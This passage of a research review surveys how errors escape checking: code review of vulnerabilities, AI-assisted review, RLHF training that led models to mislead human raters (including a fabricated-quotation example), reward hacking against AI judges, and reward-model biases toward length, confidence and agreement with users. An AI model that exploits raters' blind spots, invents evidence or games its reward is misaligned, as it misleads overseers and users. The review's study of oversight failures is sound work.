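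The researchers then told the developers that the change contained a vulnerability, without saying what kind, and let those who had missed it look again. Of the 28 who had missed the SQL injection, 13 now found it, but only 7 of the 52 who had missed the unchecked number did. Over both rounds, 81% of the developers given the SQL injection found it, compared with 32% of those given the unchecked number. Looking again probably would not have helped much without the warning, since nobody found the ordinary bug on the second look.

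Most developers who found the SQL injection on the second attempt said they had needed a reminder to think about security. In three explanations, however, developers said they had noticed the problem the first time but had not been confident enough to report it. The warning lowered their threshold for flagging. It may also have misled some developers in the other group, because in eight explanations for missing the unchecked number, developers said they had mistaken the ordinary bug for the vulnerability.

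### Reading code and running it

These developers mostly looked for faults by reading the code, but a team can also run the program. Basili and Selby (1985), in *Comparing the Effectiveness of Software Testing Strategies*, compared the two approaches with 32 professional programmers and 42 students. Each person looked for faults in three small programs, using a different technique for each. The study used four programs in total, which contained 34 faults, most of them natural and the rest planted.

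The first technique, stepwise abstraction, is a demanding form of code reading. The reader works out what each small piece of the program does, combines these pieces into a description of the whole, and compares that description with the specification, which states what the program should do. In the second, functional testing, the programmer uses the specification to choose inputs and checks the program's output. In the third, structural testing, the programmer chooses inputs that make every statement in the program run at least once.

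The professionals found about 10 percentage points more of each program's faults by reading the code than by functional testing, and 22 points more than by structural testing. They also found more faults per hour by reading, although they had believed that functional testing worked best. The students found about as many faults by reading as by functional testing.

Running a program still requires careful attention, since the testers failed to report about 30% of the faults that their own tests had made visible in the output. Structural testing was especially poor at revealing faults of omission, where the programmer had left something out, and 44% of the people using it found none of them. Readers and functional testers both did better on these faults, perhaps because they worked from the specification while looking for faults and so knew what the program should contain. The structural testers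 saw the specification only after they had finished running their tests.

Other early experiments were less favourable to reading. Basili and Selby cite one by Hetzel in which reading found fewer faults than testing, and one by Myers in which three-person reviews did about as well as testing. They point out that both used other reading methods. Stepwise abstraction makes readers reconstruct what the code does, whereas they can answer a checklist by glancing at the relevant line. Stepwise abstraction might therefore help with flaws like the unchecked number, but neither vulnerability experiment tried it. It would also be slow on a large code base, and Basili and Selby tested it only on small programs.

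### Vulnerabilities that pass real review

In everyday work, reviewers rarely comment on security. Yu, Fu and colleagues (2023), in *Security Defect Detection via Code Review*, collected 432,585 review comments from four large open-source projects. They searched the comments for keywords, read the results, and found 614 that identified a security defect, about one in 700. The search may have missed some comments, and many code changes contain no security defect, so this figure doesn't show what share of security defects reviewers catch.

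To learn which vulnerabilities reviewers miss, Paul, Turzo and Bosu (2021), in *Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?*, compared successful and unsuccessful reviews from Chromium OS, the open-source project behind the operating system of Chromebook laptops. They found 516 reviews in which somebody had pointed out a vulnerability. They also took 239 vulnerabilities that had come to light later and traced them back to 374 changes that reviewers had approved. Medical researchers call this design a case-control study. Because the researchers collected the two groups separately, the totals do not reveal what share of all vulnerabilities reviewers catch, but they do allow a comparison between types of flaw:

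| Type of flaw | Reviews that caught it | Reviews that missed it |
|---|---|---|
| Use of a function known to be dangerous | 53 | 0 |
| Failure to release a resource properly | 71 | 4 |
| Poor coordination between parallel tasks | 109 | 13 |
| Incorrect calculation | 65 | 17 |
| Faulty control of who may do what | 8 | 58 |
| Missing or inadequate check of input | 9 | 72 |
| Use of a resource after its release | 3 | 62 |

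Paul and colleagues conclude that reviewers tend to catch flaws they can recognise from a few lines, and to miss those they could find only by running the code or understanding more of the program. This agrees with the experiment on SQL injection and the unchecked number.

The table probably exaggerates the contrast, however. The researchers found the successful reviews by searching comments for words such as "race", "overflow" and "strcpy" (a dangerous function). Their list had no word for validating input, so the search would have missed a successful review that said only "validate this first". Reviews that missed the same kind of bug still entered the sample, because the researchers found those through the project's records of security bugs.

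Paul and colleagues also examined what predicted whether a review would catch a vulnerability. The strongest predictor was the number of directories (folders of code) that the change touched, with reviewers more likely to miss the flaw when there were more. The odds of catching it were 4.55 times as high when the change was a bug fix, perhaps because reviewers are more cautious with bug fixes. Reviewers who were familiar with the file were also more likely to catch the flaw. Those who had done more reviews overall were more likely to miss it, and Paul and colleagues suggest that these reviewers may have been tired or hurried, or that ordinary reviewing doesn't teach the skills that security requires.

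These are correlations, and some have other plausible explanations. Longer reviews caught more vulnerabilities, but finding a problem also makes a review longer, because the code's author has to fix it. The number of reviewers made no detectable difference, perhaps because different reviewers overlook the same flaws, or because teams assign more reviewers to difficult changes, which would hide the benefit of adding them.

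### AI-written code and AI-written reviews

Developers now often review AI-written code, and knowing that an AI wrote it may change how they read it. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tracked the eye movements of 32 software practitioners who each reviewed four short Python files. People had written all the code, but the researchers labelled some passages as the work of a fictional AI tool. Reviewers looked at a passage for longer when it carried the label, by up to 60% for more complex code. The distance their eyes jumped between points, which the researchers used to measure thoroughness, did not change. The files contained planted faults, but the researchers did not count how many the reviewers found, so it is unknown whether the extra time improved detection.

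An AI model can also write the first review. Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, tested whether this helps experienced developers. They planted 48 problems in 12 small programs and analysed 72 reviews by 29 developers. In a third of the reviews, the developer worked alone. In another third, the developer started from a review by GPT-4 and could keep, change or delete its comments. In the rest, the developer started from a review that listed every planted problem. The researchers had written this review themselves and had ChatGPT reword it, but they presented it as automatically generated.

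Developers who started from GPT-4's review reported an average of 11.8 problems, compared with 7.7 for those working alone, but the median share of planted problems found was 50% in both groups. Two outside developers rated the severity of the problems from 1 to 3. The planted problems averaged 2.2, compared with 1.8 for the extra problems developers found on their own and 1.6 for the extra problems from GPT-4, so the AI review added mostly minor points. Developers took an average of 56 minutes with GPT-4's review and 42 without it, though the difference could be due to chance.

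GPT-4's reviews contained 42% of the planted problems on average. If developers had kept all of those and found half of the others, they would have reached about 71%, but they added very little. They concentrated on the lines that GPT-4 had commented on. Together, the reviews that started from GPT-4's comments covered 371 different lines, compared with 484 for those that developers wrote alone. One of the problems GPT-4 missed was a small but decisive error in a program that converts numbers. The code passed 8 instead of 16 as the base for hexadecimal.

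When the starting review listed every planted problem, developers usually kept the whole list. They readily accepted correct comments, but the experiment included no deliberately false ones, so it did not test how well developers would reject them.

The results are weak evidence, especially about severe bugs. Most of the planted problems made the code harder to maintain rather than wrong. Each condition had only 24 reviews, and the estimate is compatible with GPT-4's review having halved or doubled the odds of finding a planted problem. GPT-4 is also much weaker than the AI reviewers of 2026. A better first review would show developers more of the problems at the start, but it might make them less inclined to search the rest of the code.

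Tufano and colleagues recommend showing developers the AI's review only after they have written their own, but developers may prefer to see it first. *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025) describes a trial of two tools at the Swedish company WirelessCar. One presented an AI review at the start, and the other answered questions on request. Developers generally preferred the first, though their preference depended on how well they knew the code and how serious the change was.

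An AI review done after a human review could still add a good deal. In *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026), researchers had ChatGPT review 179 pull requests that people had already reviewed. It repeated only 10% of the human comments, and about 40% of the additional issues it raised were meaningful. Developers would have to sort these from the rest.

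## Human raters judging answers from a model trained on human approval

Training a language model on human approval can tailor its errors to the people checking its answers, because it favours any answer that raters approve, including a wrong answer whose error they overlook. The errors in the experiments on papers and code were not tailored in this way. A 2024 experiment measured the effect by having people check outputs from before and after such training.

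### How training rewards unnoticed errors

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a common way to turn a model that continues text into an assistant that answers questions. People rate the model's answers or choose the better of two. Developers then train a reward model to predict these judgments, since asking a person about every answer would cost too much. The original model writes many new answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the original model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

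Training on human approval does not penalize errors that raters miss. Suppose raters approve 80% of correct answers, 20% of answers with obvious errors and 60% of answers with subtle errors. A model that is right half the time and otherwise makes obvious errors gets 50% of its answers approved. If its errors become subtle, approval rises to 70%, although no more answers are correct. If its errors stayed obvious, the model would have to be right 83% of the time to reach 70% approval. On hard questions, making errors subtle may be much easier than improving accuracy that much.

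Training raises the scores a model gets from the reward model, but that model will not necessarily fool people, because an answer that exploits a quirk of the reward model may look absurd to a human reader. Experiments are needed to find out whether it also fools real raters.

### Raters before and after training

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested two small models, Llama 2 7B and DeepSeek-Coder 7B, both now several generations old. Llama had to choose between two answers to each question from QuALITY, a reading test with passages of roughly 3,700 words, and argue for its choice. DeepSeek-Coder wrote programs for APPS, a collection of hard programming problems. A program counted as correct only if it passed every test supplied with the problem, 34 on average.

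For the reading questions, the researchers hired 35 experienced readers, all native English speakers. The raters had the passage and three minutes to decide which answer was right. Most people would need about 15 minutes to read the whole passage, so the raters could only search it for evidence. For the programs, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes per program and could write and run their own tests. All raters earned more for correct verdicts, and none knew whether an output came from the model before or after training.

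The researchers trained the reading model separately with two reward models. The task-specific one imitated people's judgments of similar arguments, and the general one learned from preferences on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' answers. The researchers had too few human judgments of programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests. This approximated the checks of raters in a pilot study, who had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program.

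Approval rose in all three cases, while correctness barely changed:

| | Rise in approval | Raters' error rate | Wrong outputs approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

With the task-specific reward, raters ended up doing worse than a coin toss. Wen and colleagues call an approved wrong output a false positive, but for someone looking for errors it is a miss. The raters' hit rates, meaning the share of wrong outputs they did not approve, fell from 59% to 35%, from 53% to 30% and from 70% to 52%. These rates include only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so harder questions cannot explain the drop. Each rate is based on only about 100 questions. The same untrained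 model produced both starting false positive rates for reading, 41.0% and 46.7%, which gives some idea of how much the rates vary by chance.

The changes in approval and error rates indicate that the raters became less able to tell correct answers from wrong ones, not just more lenient. Raters who are only more lenient approve more correct work as well as more wrong work, and each additional correct output they approve lowers their error rate. In programming, approval rose by 14.3 points and errors by 14.4, so practically all the additional approvals must have gone to wrong programs. With the task-specific reward, errors rose more than approvals did, so raters also rejected more correct answers than before. This calculation treats correctness as constant, which is only approximately true.

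The raters made at least as much effort after the model's training as before. They used the full three minutes on reading questions both times. On programs they spent slightly longer after training (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. Error rates rose for 71% and 76% of raters in the two reading comparisons and for 90% in programming.

Raters also reported how confident they were. After the model was trained, more raters approved wrong reading answers with complete confidence. For wrong programs, approvals rose mainly at 75% confidence, perhaps because the students knew the problems were hard. The payments discouraged raters from answering "unsure", so these figures only roughly reflect what they believed.

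### Smaller errors or more convincing presentation

Wrong outputs could have become harder to catch because the errors were smaller, or because the model presented the same errors more convincingly. The reading test partly separates these explanations because each question had only two possible answers. Whenever the model was wrong both before and after training, it had chosen the same wrong answer, so only its argument could have made the error harder to catch.

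One question, for example, asked about redirecting funds to open-access journals, which are free to read. Both versions of the model wrongly answered that publishers would have more money. The untrained model gave a vague argument about subscriptions and fees. The trained model gave what looked like quotations from the passage, estimating that open access would add $1.7 billion a year to the British economy and $16 billion to the American one. Wen and colleagues describe this evidence as fabricated. Even if it were real, a gain to the national economy would not show that publishers earned more. A rater nevertheless wrote, "Agree! statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct."

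But some errors in the arguments did become subtler. The untrained model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, which raters noticed easily. The trained model argued consistently for the wrong answer or relied on a less obvious mistake about cause and effect. The reading data therefore rule out a smaller error in the final answer as an explanation, but they don't show whether the cause was better presentation or smaller errors in the reasoning.

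In the published examples, the trained model's program is sometimes less correct than the untrained model's and sometimes more correct. In one pair, the untrained model's program passed 58.1% of the official tests and the trained model's only 32.6%, yet the rater recognized the first as wrong and approved the second. The first was clearly structured, so it was easy to see that it didn't handle one condition. The logic of the second was so tangled that the rater relied on three tests of their own, and the program passed all three. In another pair, the untrained model's program passed none of the official tests and the trained model's passed 26.8%, so the error had become somewhat smaller as well as harder to find. Across the sample, wrong programs from the trained model had fewer separate functions and more complicated logic. These measurements support the explanation based on presentation,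 although the individual pairs are hand-picked.

The programs suggest that errors may also have moved to places where raters did not look. The reward depended on the two easiest tests, so a program could fail every difficult test and still earn full marks. Raters wrote easy tests too, so they could miss errors that were neither small nor well disguised.

A better test would vary the error and the presentation independently. *Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025) did this with 800 people, each of whom read one AI-written explanation of a moral judgment about a picture and a short text. Readers noticed 69.0% of planted contradictions but only 39.4% of omissions, and they reported an error in 15.5% of sound explanations. Changing the wording had a smaller effect. Readers reported an error in 50.4% of explanations with a tentative tone and 40.5% of those with a confident tone.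 These two averages seem to include the sound explanations, so the difference may partly be because the confident tone made people less willing to report any error, real or not. Both the kind of error and its presentation can affect whether readers report an error, but the experiment cannot show how much each contributed to the 2024 results.

### A dispute over the reward

Wen and colleagues also trained the models with correctness as the reward. Correctness improved, and the share of wrong outputs that raters approved rose much less than it had with the imperfect rewards. This suggests that the imperfect rewards caused the problem, but it doesn't show whether the rewards used in practice are as poor.

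In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue that it is not. They inspected the code and found that the reward models for the reading task were given the question, the two answers and the argument, but not the passage. The reward models could therefore reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it. The model being trained was given only the opening of each passage. When Chandna, Fluri and Carroll had GPT-4o compare the shortened passages with the originals, it classified more than 86% as lacking the information needed to answer the question, which would leave the model able to do little except guess and make the guess sound good.

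The critics then reran the training with the general reward and the original set-up. The reward again rose without a rise in accuracy, and the trained model gave the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time. Next they gave both models the full passages, switched to the newer Llama 3.1 8B and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they shortened the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, though the reward no longer rose at the expense of accuracy. The missing text therefore explains why the model learned so little, but the change of model or the order of reasoning and answering must also have affected whether it exploited the reward.

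In a reply published with the critique, the original researchers say they withheld the passage on purpose, to imitate people who have no time to check a long document. They add that RLHF software commonly shortens inputs, and that they never instructed the models to deceive anyone or directly rewarded them for doing so. Chandna and colleagues object that the paper did not mention these limitations. This objection is partly unfair, because a table in the paper's appendix lists the reward models' inputs without the passage. But a reader could easily miss what this means, and the paper repeatedly describes its training as standard.

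The critics have the stronger argument that the reading experiment was not typical. Real raters may skim a document, but they can look up a quotation, as the raters in this experiment could. A reward model that is never given the document cannot penalise an invented quotation. The human results are still valid measurements, because people did read those outputs and approve more of the wrong ones. They show what can happen when a reward model cannot check the evidence, but they are weak evidence of how often ordinary RLHF has this effect.

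The programming result is less vulnerable to the criticism. About a third of the problem descriptions were cut short, and a limit on program length may have encouraged dense code, but the critics doubt that these problems explain most of the effect. The critics did not retrain the programming model or repeat any of the human ratings. The main weakness is that the model's reward came from two easy tests, not human approval.

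### Raters and newer models

No published study appears to have repeated the before-and-after comparison with human raters on a newer model, but the underlying problem persists in stronger systems when an AI replaces the human rater. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class to satisfy a weaker AI judge on mathematics problems, and its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) describes a more extreme form of training that rewarded only shifts in a recipient's belief. False information and misrepresentation became more common, especially when the recipient was hard to persuade.

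In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman, Murali and colleagues, 2026), 86 programmers judged assertions, which are lines of code that state what a function's result must satisfy. They recognised 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the incorrect ones, a sensitivity (d′) of about 0.6, and were equally confident about both. The decisive error can be small. One of the paper's examples is an assertion for a function that checks whether any two numbers in a list are close together. It contains the condition `i != j`, apparently to stop a number from being compared with itself. But `i` and `j` stand for the numbers' values instead of their positions, so the assertion also ignores two equal numbers, which are as close as numbers can be.

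Explanations did not improve the programmers' accuracy overall, and poor explanations made them more confident than no explanation did. But the assertions came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so the study is better evidence about people than about current models.

What an explanation argues for may matter more than whether there is one. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, showed high-school graduates answers by the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 to science and mathematics problems too hard for them to check. Half of the answers were wrong. Their published rates imply the following:

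| What people saw | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 61% | 53% |
| Answer and the model's reasoning | 76% | 55% |
| Answer and an argument for it | 75% | 58% |
| Answer and arguments for and against it | 68% | 47% |

In a study by Palod and colleagues, one-sided explanations raised acceptance of correct answers much more than acceptance of wrong ones. They conclude that such explanations persuade people whether or not the answer is right, but each group had about 25 people, so the differences for wrong answers could be chance. Presenting both sides looks promising, but the evidence for it is equally weak.

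People can learn to distrust a bad source if somebody tells them when it was wrong. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had people discuss reasoning questions with an AI assistant. When participants learned the right answer after each conversation, an assistant that was always wrong persuaded them 21% of the time, compared with 67% for one that was always right. Without that feedback, the assistant that was always wrong persuaded them 48% of the time, compared with 38% for the one that was always right. The researchers told the assistants which answer to defend, so this was not a test of RLHF. But raters who supply approval for training often work without such feedback, because developers who already knew the right answers could reward those directly.

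Better models may also make the raters' task harder by making errors rarer. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), people sorting items missed 51.1% of the targets when only one item in ten was a target. Much like the radiologists reading mammograms, they missed fewer when targets were more common. Combining more people's judgments usually reduced errors, but in one experiment it increased the misses when targets were rare. Taking a majority vote usually won't catch an error that most people overlook.

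## Reward models comparing answers that differ by a word

A reward model can miss an error as small as a single word. *RM-BENCH* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) gives an example about Schrödinger's cat, the imaginary cat in a sealed box that is both alive and dead until somebody looks. In the correct one-sentence answer, the cat illustrates quantum superposition, in which something is in two states at once. Replacing "superposition" with "entanglement", which links the states of two particles, makes the sentence false. The reward model URM-LLaMa-3-8B scored the correct sentence 4.48 and the false one 4.47. It scored the false sentence 4.66 when a clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics was added to the end.

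### What a reward model learns from pairs

Reward models commonly learn from pairs of answers to the same question, one preferred and one rejected. Training adjusts the model to reduce a quantity called the loss:

loss = −log σ(r⁺ − r⁻), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

Here r⁺ is the score of the preferred answer and r⁻ is the score of the rejected one. The sigmoid function σ converts the difference r⁺ − r⁻ into the model's estimated probability that a person would prefer the first answer. Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of 2.9 points gives about 95%.

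The correct sentence about the cat scores 0.01 higher than its one-word variant, a difference that the sigmoid converts to 50.2%. It scores 0.18 lower than the longer false sentence, which gives 45.5%. These percentages assume the model's scores are on the scale set by this loss, but the order of the scores doesn't depend on this.

The loss depends only on the difference between the two answers' total scores, so training strengthens any feature that helps separate preferred answers from rejected ones. In most training pairs the answers differ in many ways, and the preferred one may be longer and better organised as well as using the right technical term. Any particular term appears in few pairs, but the answers differ in length in almost every pair.

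Length also helps to predict which answer people chose. *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) reports that the longer answer is preferred in 56% to 63% of pairs across open datasets. If the figure were 60% and a reward model's only input were which answer is longer, it would minimise the loss by scoring the longer answer ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.41 points, higher. In the example, the correct word added 0.01 points and the extra clause added 0.19.

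Differences in style can also prevent a model from learning about the word. Each pair adjusts the model in proportion to 1 − σ(r⁺ − r⁻), which is 0.5 when the model is undecided. If length and formatting already make the model 95% sure of the right answer, this factor falls to 0.05, and the model learns little else from the pair. But when two answers are identical except for one word, the model can reduce the loss only by responding differently to that word.

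### How RM-Bench builds its comparisons

Earlier tests of reward models often paired an answer from a strong model with one from a weak model, so a reward model could do well by recognising the strong model's style. Liu and colleagues used GPT-4o to write both answers in most pairs for RM-Bench. The test has 1,327 pairs in four areas.

The 129 chat pairs contain planted factual errors. The researchers showed GPT-4o 23 examples of how to corrupt a sentence and then had it insert an error into its own correct answer. People checked that the original answer was right and the altered one wrong.

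The errors in the 529 mathematics pairs and 228 coding pairs occurred naturally. GPT-4o answered each question several times, and the researchers used known solutions and software tests to pick one right answer and one wrong one. One coding problem asks for the nearest whole number, with halves rounded away from zero, so 14.5 should become 15. The wrong program uses Python's built-in `round` function, which turns 14.5 into 14.

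The remaining 441 pairs concern safety. In these, the better answer refuses a harmful request or helps with a harmless one that sounds alarming. An uncensored version of Llama wrote the harmful answers.

Each answer then appears in three styles: a short summary, a detailed answer in plain text, and a detailed answer with Markdown formatting such as headings and bold type. Comparing every version of the correct answer with every version of the wrong one gives nine comparisons, which Liu and colleagues sort into three levels of difficulty:

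| | Wrong answer: short | Wrong answer: detailed | Wrong answer: detailed with Markdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Correct answer: short** | Normal | Hard | Hard |
| **Correct answer: detailed** | Easy | Normal | Hard |
| **Correct answer: detailed with Markdown** | Easy | Easy | Normal |

The easy, normal and hard scores are each the average accuracy over that score's three cells. A reward model that always chose the more elaborate style would score 100% on easy comparisons, about 50% on normal ones and 0% on hard ones. A model that ignored style would score about the same on all three.

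Only the short chat answers are close to matched pairs. The mathematics and coding answers came from separate attempts, so they can differ throughout. Among the detailed chat answers, the wrong ones are about 16% longer on average, so a model that favours longer answers has a slight bias towards the wrong one even in a normal comparison. Some labels are also debatable. Physicists do describe the cat in the example as entangled with the radioactive atom in its box, although the sentence goes on to describe superposition.

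Accuracy also doesn't measure how much higher the correct answer scores. RM-Bench would count 4.48 against 4.47 as a complete success, but a developer who used those scores to train another model would reward it 19 times as much for adding the clause as for correcting the word.

### The 2024 results

Liu and colleagues tested nearly 40 reward models. The best, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, chose the correct answer 70.1% of the time on average. It scored 89.0% on easy comparisons, 74.7% on normal ones and 46.6%, slightly worse than chance, on hard ones, where style favoured the wrong answer. Its score of 95.7% in safety raised the average considerably, as it scored only 69.5% in chat, 60.6% in mathematics and 54.5% in coding. On the hard comparisons, it scored 28.4% in mathematics and 30.7% in coding.

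Most of the leading models favoured elaborate answers, but SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct favoured short ones, scoring 57.5% on easy comparisons and 69.4% on hard ones. A high score on hard comparisons can therefore come partly from a preference for short answers, so it is difficult to interpret without the other two scores.

Nemotron-340B scores correctness separately from verbosity, but its correctness scores clearly separated good from bad answers only in the safety pairs. In mathematics and coding, the scores of right and wrong answers largely overlapped.

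RM-Bench scores may help predict how well a reward model works in training. Liu and colleagues compared four reward models with the language models trained on their scores. They found a correlation of 0.55 between the reward models' RM-Bench results and the language models' performance on other tasks. For RewardBench, an older test, the correlation was 0.21. With only four reward models, though, the 0.55 correlation could be due to chance (p = 0.07).

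### RightDiff: listing the differences before judging

The models that did best on RM-Bench in 2024 score each answer separately, so they never compare the two sentences about the cat directly. A generative reward model can read both answers and write out its reasoning before it chooses. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *RIGHTDIFF*, trained such a model to work in four steps:

1. **List the differences.** The model lists up to six differences, with a short quotation from each answer, and marks each one as material or immaterial. A material difference affects how useful the answer is, for example by changing a conclusion or breaking an instruction. Length and formatting are immaterial unless the user asked for them.
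2. **Derive criteria.** It turns the material differences into two to five rules that a reader could check. The rules may not mention either answer or reveal which one is right.
3. **Apply the criteria.** For each rule, it decides whether the first answer is better, the second is better, or they tie.
4. **Judge.** It weighs the results by importance instead of counting them, and picks a winner.

Given the correct sentence about the cat and the longer false one, RightDiff should mark the change from "superposition" to "entanglement" as material and the extra clause as immaterial. This would keep the clause from influencing the verdict, but the model would still have to identify the correct term.

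To teach RightDiff the procedure, Chen and colleagues had a much larger model write demonstrations. When writing the criteria, the larger model could see the question and the list of differences but not the full answers, which made it harder to choose an answer first and then invent criteria to justify the choice. The researchers discarded demonstrations that reached the wrong verdict or contained quotations that did not appear in the answers. They trained RightDiff on 50,000 of the rest, then had it practise on 5,000 further comparisons that it sometimes got right and sometimes wrong.

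During this practice, its reward was

R = R_out × R_align

R_out is 1 if RightDiff picks the right winner and 0 otherwise. R_align measures how well the differences and criteria it lists match a reference list drawn from the teacher's work. Another model gives each match a score between 0 and 1, and R_align is the sum of these scores divided by the number of points on the reference list. If the list has four points and RightDiff matches three of them with scores of 1, 0.8 and 0.6, R_align is 2.4/4, or 0.6. The reward is then 0.6 if the verdict is correct and 0 if it is wrong.

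Two rules make this reward harder to exploit. RightDiff gets credit for no more claims than there are points on the reference list, so a long list of guesses does not help. Each claim can match only one point, so a vague remark cannot count several times.

RightDiff did better when its training reward used the reference list. After learning from the demonstrations alone, it scored 73.5% on RM-Bench. Further training that rewarded only correct verdicts lowered this to 71.8%, while the rate of correct verdicts without matching evidence rose from 11.5% to 21.6%. With the full reward, which also rewards matching evidence, accuracy reached 76.1% and that rate fell to 5.1%. The gain in accuracy is more informative than the drop in unsupported verdicts, which is partly a direct result of rewarding matching evidence.

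Chen and colleagues call their results state of the art, but they compare RightDiff with no leading model of 2026, and many of the models they do include date from 2024, such as GPT-4o (72.5%) and Claude 3.5 Sonnet (61.0%). The strongest open competitor, JudgeLRM, scored 74.4%. RightDiff did relatively well in chat (73.1%, against 67.2% for GPT-4o), but in coding it was no better than GPT-4o (63.2% against 63.6%). These figures average over the three levels of difficulty, so they do not show how well RightDiff resists a misleading style.

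The comparison also omits *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a family of conventional reward models that give each answer a single score. The version built on Qwen3-8B, which is also RightDiff's base model, scored 82.6%. But it was trained on 26 million pairs, several hundred times as many as RightDiff, so its higher score does not show that listing differences is the worse method.

### Better training pairs and the best scores

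The strongest *Skywork-Reward-V2* model has the best published RM-Bench score, 96.0%. It scored 97.6% on easy comparisons, 96.9% on normal ones and 93.5% on hard ones. The model has only 8 billion parameters and uses the ordinary pairwise loss, so that loss does not prevent a reward model from detecting small errors.

The main change was how the developers chose training pairs. Human annotators checked factual claims with a search engine and had AI models run code to see whether it worked. The developers then looked for new pairs similar to those their current reward model got wrong, and AI models labelled these using the human-checked pairs as a guide. In an earlier test, adding 12 million pairs without this selection and checking did not improve the starting model.

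The base model matters too. Trained on the same 26 million pairs, Llama 3.1 8B scored 92.8%, about ten points more than Qwen3-8B. The model that scored 96.0% also started from Llama, but its training included rejected pairs whose labels the developers had reversed.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder successor to RewardBench, and models score about 20 points lower on it. In most questions, a model has to rank one good answer above three others, so guessing would succeed a quarter of the time. The best Skywork model scored 86.5%. This may no longer be the record, because Wizwand's *reward modeling* page, which collects benchmark results, lists 92.1% without naming the model.

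Skywork's weakest area on RewardBench 2 was following precise instructions, where it scored 67.8%, compared with 87.9% on factual accuracy. A small error can decide these questions, because an answer that breaks an exact instruction is wrong no matter how good the rest is.

### Biases that remain in newer models

A high score on RM-Bench does not rule out other biases, including a new one about length. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models, including three from the Skywork-Reward-V2 family. For each school mathematics question, it compared a wrong answer with a correct one of similar length and with a correct one more than twice as long. The oldest model favoured long answers. Several newer ones had the opposite bias and were more likely to prefer the wrong answer when the correct one was long. Their developers had tried to remove the preference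 for long answers and had apparently overcorrected.

Some tests of debiasing methods cannot detect this kind of overcorrection. *BiasReducer* (2026), for example, uses RM-Bench's hard comparisons and a set of conversations in which people preferred a shorter answer to a longer one with at least as much formatting. A model that always chose the shorter, plainer answer would score almost perfectly on both.

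When a correct answer began with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think", the models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. All five models also scored wrong answers higher when they sounded certain than when they sounded unsure. Human readers have shown a similar weakness, reporting fewer errors in confidently worded explanations.

The models also tended to favour answers that agreed with the user. Fein and colleagues took questions that each reward model could answer correctly and added a wrong suggestion to the user's message. The models then favoured the wrong suggestion in 24% to 63% of cases. This could be a serious problem for oversight, because a small error in the user's question could make the reward model favour an answer that repeats it.

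### Removing a bias without losing accuracy

Fein and colleagues could remove some of these biases without retraining. A reward model represents each answer internally as a long list of numbers, h, before converting it into a score. They averaged these lists for long answers and for short ones, and used the difference between the averages as a direction, p, scaled to length 1. Then they removed the part of each answer's representation that lies along this direction:

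h′ = h − (p · h) p

This reduced the biases about length and doubt and, in some models, the bias about the order of the options. Removing all three only lowered average accuracy on RewardBench 2 from 70.1% to 69.3%. The method did not work for the bias toward agreeing with the user, because removing the tendency to accept wrong suggestions also made the models less likely to accept correct ones. The models apparently use much the same internal signal for both.

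Wang and colleagues instead changed how much each training pair counts. They trained a reward model based on Gemma 2 9B and estimated how increasing the weight of each of 74,508 pairs would affect its performance on RM-Bench's easy, normal and hard comparisons. They then retrained it with weights chosen to improve the hard score while letting the easy score fall, which meant reversing the preferred answer in about 5% of pairs.

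| | Easy | Normal | Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 87.6% | 70.6% | 42.4% | 66.9% |
| New weights | 73.6% | 69.1% | 56.6% | 66.4% |

The retrained model relied less on style, but it was no better at telling right answers from wrong ones when their styles matched. A second set of weights, with separate targets for each subject, raised the hard score by 10.2 points and lowered the easy score by 5.6. The normal score again hardly changed. In coding, the original model scored only 52.2% when the styles matched, so style bias was not its main problem there.

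RM-Bench was also a poor independent test of these models because Wang and colleagues used it to choose the weights. On RewardBench 2, accuracy fell by 1.4 points with the first set of weights and by 4.3 with the second.

The first set also had an unwanted effect on safety, making the model much worse at preferring a helpful answer to an unnecessary refusal. Its accuracy on easy comparisons of this kind fell from 96.3% to 52.2%. Wang and colleagues traced much of the drop to 2,112 training pairs in which a long, helpful answer was preferred to a short refusal. The new weights had reduced the influence of these pairs, apparently in part because the preferred answer was longer. Restoring their normal weight recovered about two thirds of the lost accuracy and left the improvement on hard comparisons intact.

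Developers can also create new training pairs to counter a bias. *RewardExplainer* (2026) describes a method that identifies superficial features that raise a reward model's scores, adds them to rejected answers while trying to keep the content the same, and trains the model on the results. Wang and colleagues also cite a proof, for a simplified model, that adding pairs of equally good answers differing only in style makes a reward model less vulnerable to such features.

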